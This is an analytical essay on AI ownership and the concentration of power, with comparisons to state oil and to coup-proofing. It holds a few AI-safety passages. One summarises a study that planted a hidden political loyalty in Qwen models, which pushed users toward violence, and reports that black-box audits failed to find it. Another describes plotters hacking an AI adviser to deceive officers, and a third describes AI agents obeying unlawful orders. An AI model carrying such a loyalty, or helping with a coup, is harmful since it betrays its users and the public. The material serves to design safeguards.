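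Paasha Mahdavi assembled data on 187 countries over 116 years and separated governments that ran oil production from those that owned the oil but left companies in charge. In *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival*, a chapter of his book *Power Grab*, Mahdavi (2020) found that nationalising production increased the state's share of oil income and made leaders and their regimes more likely to stay in power. A leader who controls the wells can pump faster when money is short, even if this damages production later.

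Nationalising oil doesn't keep every leader in power. Muammar Qaddafi lasted for decades after nationalising Libya's oil, but the Shah of Iran fell less than six years after taking full control of production in 1973. *Book Review Roundtable* (Bauerle Danzman, Weinthal and colleagues, 2021) discusses Mahdavi's explanation that the Shah never controlled the sale and distribution of the oil and so couldn't keep his profits stable.

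*Petro-friends* (Lee 2021) found that foreign private ownership of oil also helps leaders stay in office. Lee studied 120 developing countries from 1962 to 2006, using a scale that ran from state ownership (or no oil) through state ownership with foreign participation to full foreign ownership. With each step towards foreign ownership, a leader's odds of losing office in a given year were about 35% lower. The result was almost the same when Lee compared only oil producers.

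One reason may be that foreign governments protect leaders who let their companies in. After 1973, each step on the scale was associated with about two and a half times as many foreign military interventions to support the leader. In 1990, riots threatened President Omar Bongo of Gabon, where a French company was the largest oil producer. France sent troops, officially to protect French citizens. Bongo stayed in power for 42 years in all.

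Lee's results are hard to reconcile with Mahdavi's, although the two classify ownership differently. Mahdavi may have found that rulers can avoid answering to the public by collecting the oil money directly, and Lee that they can do so by having a foreign protector. The American government would not need foreign troops to protect it, so Mahdavi's result is more relevant to a government takeover of AI in the United States.

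### Do unchecked leaders nationalise more?

Nationalisation could accompany long rule without causing it, because a dictator who already ignores the courts is likely to find it easier both to seize an oil company and to stay in office. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, found that governments were most likely to create national oil companies when oil prices were high, when few institutions limited the leader, and after other countries had done the same. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, also found that nationalisations from 1960 to 2002 were more likely when prices were high and institutions weak. High prices make the effect of nationalisation harder to isolate, because they bring a government more money whether or not it nationalises.

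In his later book, Mahdavi argues that leaders who fear losing power are the most likely to nationalise oil production, because they need money quickly. Such leaders would normally lose power sooner than others, so comparing them with secure leaders could understate how much nationalisation helped them. A ruler can have few legal limits and still be insecure, like a general surrounded by ambitious generals, so the error could go either way. Jones Luong and Weinthal argue, by contrast, that nationalising is easier for leaders with few challengers and other sources of income.

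Bauerle Danzman suggests another explanation for Mahdavi's pattern. Oil companies may refuse to renegotiate with a leader they expect to fall, leaving the leader no way to get more money except seizure. The Shah nationalised only after the British-led oil companies had rejected his attempt to renegotiate.

The evidence that nationalising oil keeps leaders in power comes mostly from leaders who already faced few limits. It is therefore a stronger warning about a president who seizes an AI company by decree than about a Congress that buys one after a public debate.

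### Norway and Venezuela

Norway's government owns two-thirds of Equinor, its main oil company, and Norway is still one of the world's most democratic countries. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press, before it found oil. Norwegians also still pay high taxes. The government saves its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per person and limits how much it spends from the fund each year.

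Other evidence supports Holden's view. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Andersen and Ross say other studies show that oil income keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democratic.

A democratic past doesn't always protect accountability when the state owns the oil. Venezuela was a democracy when it nationalised its oil in 1976, but Hugo Chávez later used the national oil company for his own political ends while he dismantled the checks on his power. Norway was also a democracy when it chose state ownership, so neither democracy nor state ownership explains why accountability survived there but not in Venezuela.

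One possible reason is how each country divided authority over its oil. *Institutions and the “Resource Curse”*, a study of oil-related bribery, argues that corruption is more likely when a state oil company awards production contracts than when a ministry does, because the company is harder to supervise. In Norway, a ministry awards the licences. If the United States owned an AI developer, a similar rule would keep the developer from deciding which other companies could build on its models.

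### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine compare AI that can replace most workers to oil because such AI takes huge amounts of capital, few people control it, and its owners would not need many others to make money. They expect governments and companies to stop investing in people who no longer bring in any revenue. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue. By their figures, Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia's gets 75%. If taxes on AI companies approached those shares of public revenue, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that governments no longer depended on their people.

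The United States is far from that point. The federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year and taxes company profits at 21%. If AI companies made $1 trillion in taxable profit, they would pay $210 billion, or about 4% of federal revenue. To provide 30%, they would need profits of about $7 trillion, more than all American companies combined make now. That could happen only if AI took over a very large part of the economy.

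In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument that does not depend on who owns AI. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because these institutions need their work. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century. If AI ended that need, companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would weaken people's deliberate influence too. Even a government that taxed private AI companies without owning them could lose its reason to represent citizens.

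This creates a problem for people who want to tax AI early. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* calls for a tax on AI use before governments stop caring about their citizens, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests spending some AI tax revenue on oversight. Both ideas make sense while the tax is a small part of the budget, but if it became a large part, the government would depend on the companies it was supposed to supervise.

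AI differs from oil in several ways that give other people more influence over its owners, at least for now.

| What the owner needs | Oil | AI today | If AI replaced most workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Mostly foreign buyers | Businesses and individuals, many of them at home | Perhaps mainly governments and automated companies |
| Staff | Few, and sometimes foreign | Scarce researchers who can leave | Very few |
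| Equipment | Wells and pipelines that last for years | Advanced chips, mostly made in Taiwan | Chips, unless the country makes its own |
| Something lasting to sell | Oil that stays in the ground until someone pumps it | Models that competitors may overtake in months | Still new models, unless competition ends |

A government that seizes an oil field can sell its oil for decades. If it seized an AI developer, the researchers might quit, and it would soon have to pay for another model. It would also still need foreign chips, so Taiwan would have more influence over it than suppliers have over most oil exporters. That influence might restrain the government abroad without giving its own citizens more say.

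These differences would matter less if AI could do the researchers' work and the government could make its own chips. Drago and Laine also point out that, unlike oil, AI doesn't run out, and that it could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. Saudi Arabia, despite its oil, still needs people to run its ministries and army.

### Private owners and political money

When Western companies controlled most of the world's oil, much of the profit left the countries where it was produced. By contrast, most owners of American AI companies live in the United States, where the government regulates those companies, and some owners already fund election campaigns there. Private ownership therefore keeps AI's profits away from officials but gives them to people who can use the money to influence those officials. This danger is smaller while companies support opposing political sides and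 the government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's work.

If AI did most of that work, private ownership would offer much less protection. Politicians would depend on a few companies for both public revenue and campaign money. State ownership would end those donations, but the officials who collected the income would also run the models and command the police.

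## Which arrangements keep the most checks on power

Company owners and officials would both be dangerous without outside checks, so it matters which checks an arrangement would keep. The number of developers isn't enough to judge an arrangement by. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that neither narrow nor wide access to powerful AI is automatically safe, because much depends on whether people can contest decisions about its use.

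### Five arrangements compared

The scores below are judgments about how well each check would restrain whoever controls frontier AI, whether a company head or a head of state. Reasonable people could disagree with several of them. The scores are for a democracy like the United States in late 2026, assuming that courts and elections work and that developers still need human staff. The last column shows how easily the country could later switch to another arrangement.

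| Arrangement | Refusal | Exposure | Rivalry | Legal overruling | Removal | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several lightly regulated companies | Medium | Medium | Strong | Weak | Weak | Possible for now |
| Several licensed and inspected companies | Medium | Strong | Medium | Strong | Medium | Easy |
| Several companies part-owned by the state | Weak | Medium | Medium | Medium | Strong | Possible |
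| One state-run project | Weak | Weak | Weak | Medium | Medium | Hard |
| An international project | Strong | Medium | Weak | Weak | Weak | Possible |

Lightly regulated companies face the most rivalry, because customers, staff and the government can all turn to another developer. But courts can enforce only the rules that exist, and founders may hold enough votes to keep their jobs, as Anthropic's probably do. A government could add rules later, but it may not always be able to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve or someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Because the point of no return may go unrecognised, Barnett recommends acting early, with measures whose downsides are fairly small today.

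Licensing adds inspectors, who can find faults in a model the company has never sold. It also gives an agency or a court the power to stop a project. It weakens competition somewhat, because licences cost newcomers more than established companies and the industry may capture the agency. Voters still can't dismiss a company's chief executive, but they can replace politicians who supervise one badly. If licences expire, as the East India Company's charter did, the government also has to reconsider the arrangement regularly.

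Part ownership scores best on removal because public directors with half the votes could help dismiss a chief executive. But those votes also make it harder for a company to refuse the government. Developers with a common owner may compete less, and a government that wants dividends may regulate them less strictly. The government could sell its shares later, but people who had come to expect a yearly payment would object.

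In a single state-run project, staff who refuse an order have no other developer to join, and secrecy keeps out most people who might expose abuse. Congress could still cut the project's funding, and voters could replace the president. Returning to private development would be hard, because companies would have to rebuild their teams while the government kept its models. Forethought suggests giving legislators a say in appointing and dismissing the project's top officials.

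The international project's strong score for refusal depends on the kill switches and divided model weights in Forethought's plan, which would let a foreign government stop the machines even if every employee obeyed orders. The United States would probably prefer a project without these safeguards, and that version's score would be weak. No court could easily force a powerful member to obey the treaty, and most of the people affected couldn't vote out the governments in charge.

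A court or an electorate can't correct an abuse that nobody exposes, so adding up the scores would be misleading. For that reason, the single state-run project comes last in this judgment. Licensed and inspected companies come first because they are the only arrangement without a weak score. The order of the other three depends on whether one fears company heads or governments more.

### How much rivalry has to help

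Several developers can check one another, but they also have several leaders, any of whom might try to seize power. An invented calculation shows how much rivalry has to achieve to make up for this. Suppose each developer's leader has a 5% chance of attempting a seizure, and an attempt by the leader of a single, unchecked developer succeeds half the time. The total risk is

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

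Now suppose there are four independent developers, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. The chance that at least one leader succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05s)⁴.

If rivalry made no difference and s stayed at 50%, the risk would be 1 − 0.975⁴, or 9.6%, almost four times as high as with one developer. To find where the two cases are equally risky, set the total to 2.5%:

(1 − 0.05s)⁴ = 0.975

1 − 0.05s = 0.99369

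s = 0.00631 ÷ 0.05 = 0.126, or about 12.6%.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Total risk with four developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9.6% |
| 25% | 4.9% |
| 12.6% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1.0% |

Four developers are safer than one only if rivalry stops about three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. With three developers, the break-even figure is about 16.8%.

The 50% has a loose historical parallel. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Army officers led most of those coups, often in young states, so this record is poor evidence about a chief executive in California.

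The benefit of rivalry disappears if one government can command all four developers. Suppose the head of state also has a 5% chance of attempting a seizure and can order every developer to help. No rival opposes the attempt, so it again succeeds half the time. The risk from the head of state alone is therefore 2.5%, the same as from one unchecked developer, and adding more developers under the same command would not reduce it.

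Rivalry would still offer some protection against the company heads. If it cut their success rate to 5%, the combined risk from them and the head of state would be

1 − 0.990 × 0.975 = 0.035, or 3.5%.

With one developer and the same head of state, the figure would be 4.9%. But developers can protect the country from its own government only if they can refuse an order and stay in business. Anthropic did both in 2026, but the Department of War turned to OpenAI instead.

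### Rival armies and rival developers

Rulers have long tried to prevent coups by setting armed forces against one another. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad led the last of them and was still in power when Quinlivan wrote, almost thirty years later. Asad, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family each kept a second army, separate from the regular one and loyal to the regime. Saudi Arabia recruited its National Guard from tribes that had fought for the kingdom's founder, and based much of it between the capital and the regular army. Such a force only has to stop disloyal troops near the palace, not win a civil war.

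*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that these rival forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. A second AI supplier would similarly do little to stop a coup if its systems did not resist it.

However, rival forces don't reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force makes an attempt more likely in the following year. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that rival forces can cause resentment in the regular army and make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. Rivalry between AI developers might also provoke attempts if a leader feared that someone else would move first. In the invented example, if rivalry raised each leader's chance of making an attempt from 5% to 10%, the break-even success rate would fall from 12.6% to about 6.3%.

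The evidence comes from 110 countries over fifty years, but De Bruin warns that it concerns traditional military coups in places with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It does not cover elected leaders who try to stay in office. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that these methods give rulers more time but leave the underlying risk of a coup high.

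Having several AI suppliers could also make it harder for coup plotters to bluff others into believing that they have almost won. Singh's *Seizing power*, a study of 471 coup attempts, treats this bluff as central to a successful coup. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is almost complete. An adviser from another company could contradict that message before officers believed it, provided the plotters had not hacked that adviser too.

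All these methods can protect a ruler as well as a constitution. Saddam's Republican Guard made him hard to overthrow but gave Iraqis no more say in how he governed. Buying AI from four developers that all answered only to the president would make the president safer from a disloyal supplier, but it would do nothing to help Congress and the courts check the president. Protecting the constitution requires some of those systems to answer to someone else. This has a drawback, since Quinlivan found that dividing forces to prevent coups weakened them against foreign enemies. A government that feared losing a war might not accept that weakness.

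### Safeguards that help under any owner

Some safeguards would be useful whether companies or governments owned frontier AI. One is an independent audit for secret loyalty, which works much better if auditors can see how a developer trained its model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this by planting a secret loyalty to one politician in three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. When a user held extreme views that would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence or sabotage, in about 70% of conversations. They did so in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

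Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models. None revealed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician to ask about. Even then, asking the model directly, the most successful method, worked in only 10 to 17% of tries. By contrast, an AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher percentages.

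These were small models with a narrow loyalty, and a company head could give auditors a cleaned-up copy of the data. Forethought therefore wants auditors to also see the training code and its change history. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone with access can check whether the model has changed since the audit.

A model also needs rules about which orders to refuse. Soldiers and officials who carry out a criminal order risk prison, but, as Lawfare notes, nobody can meaningfully punish an AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) warns that government AI agents might therefore obey unlawful orders more readily than human employees would. It calls such agents "AI henchmen" and proposes designing AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the person in charge.

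Requiring AI to obey the law may not be enough, because existing laws were written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions, such as reading citizens' public posts, are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Forethought adds that planting a secret loyalty in an AI may not currently be illegal, so models need a separate rule against helping with it. A leader could also give a model false information about events, or use a stronger AI to find a legal excuse that human soldiers would never take seriously.

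State agencies should buy critical systems from several developers. Forethought warns that this can fail unnoticed, because many defence contractors may build their products on one developer's model. Forethought also suggests dividing command so that no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Major orders might need approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto.

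Legislatures and courts need their own access to strong AI, or they will depend on the executive to tell them what the AI can do. Forethought recommends sharing planning and strategy tools with representatives of every major party, and telling them who uses a developer's computing power and for what. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes independent oversight bodies that can subpoena evidence. Either measure would have given Congress more information than it had about the Manhattan Project, which only a handful of members knew about and could not freely discuss with the rest.

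Whistleblowers need a secure way to report abuse and protection from retaliation. Developers could also train AI systems to alert people outside the plotter's control when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would matter more as AI replaced the staff who might have spoken up, and someone would have to screen out false alarms.

Finally, separate bodies should own an AI developer, regulate it and use its models, to avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. A safety agency could report to Congress, not to the department that buys the AI. The agency would also need limits. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes cooling-off periods to keep companies from capturing a regulator, along with oversight boards and expiry dates to keep the state from abusing the regulator.

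Someone could switch off each of these safeguards. The last column of this table suggests, again as a judgment, what would make that harder.

| Safeguard | Who could switch it off | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalty | A company head who withholds data, or a president who classifies the findings | A law that forbids the use of unaudited models |
| AI that follows the law | Whoever can retrain the model, or a legislature that changes the law | Outside tests of every new version |
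| Several suppliers | A president or defence department that bans or drops suppliers | Congress's refusal to pay for a single supplier |
| Access for legislatures and courts | A president who withholds it, or a majority party that doesn't use it | A legal right to access for the minority party |
| Whistleblower protection | An employer who retaliates, or prosecutors who treat reports as leaks | A protected channel to Congress and the courts |
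| Separate owner, regulator and user | Congress, or a president who puts allies in charge of all three | Fixed terms and dismissal only for good cause |

When a private company builds the AI, the company's head holds some of these controls and the president holds others. In a state-run project, the president could hold nearly all of them. That concentration of power is a stronger argument against a single state project than any claim that officials are worse people than executives.

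Forethought expects safeguards to help even though a determined leader could remove many of them, because some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. It also argues that a government can't on its own rewrite a supplier's terms of service, though the government's punishment of Anthropic makes this less reassuring.

### The ranking in three settings

The ranking assumes that nobody knows in advance whether companies or the government will behave worse. If people did know, they would rank the arrangements differently.

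If the government is trustworthy and the companies are reckless, lightly regulated companies fall to last place, because competitors may copy a dangerous shortcut instead of exposing it. Licensing stays first, but a single state-run project comes close, since its main danger is a bad government and it would reduce the race between companies. But governments change. Suppose, for illustration, that each presidential election had a 10% chance of producing a government that abused the project. The chance of at least one such government over five elections would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Under licensing, other developers would still be operating if such a government took power.

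If the companies are trustworthy and the government is abusive, lightly regulated companies move to first place because officials have the fewest legal powers over them. Licensing drops because officials could deny licences to their critics, but it drops less if the agency must persuade a court before blocking a model. Part ownership does worse than licensing because the government could use its votes against executives who resisted, and a state-run project comes last. Light regulation still gives companies only limited protection. The government blacklisted Anthropic without any AI licensing law, using its existing powers over military suppliers.

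An alliance between a president and the head of one company is the hardest case to guard against. Under light regulation, the other developers would have reason to expose it, but no right to examine the secret models their competitor had sold to the army. Licensing could make matters worse if the inspectors answered to the president, who could have them approve the ally's models and reject everyone else's. Part ownership would give the president leverage over the remaining companies too. In a state-run project, the project's head would already work for the president, so the two would hardly need a secret agreement.

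An international project is the best protection against such an alliance if the kill switches work, because foreign governments would not be part of the deal and could shut down the half of the computing power that is outside the United States. If the United States refused to allow kill switches, the best remaining choice would be licensed companies with inspectors who report to Congress and can go to court without the president's permission.
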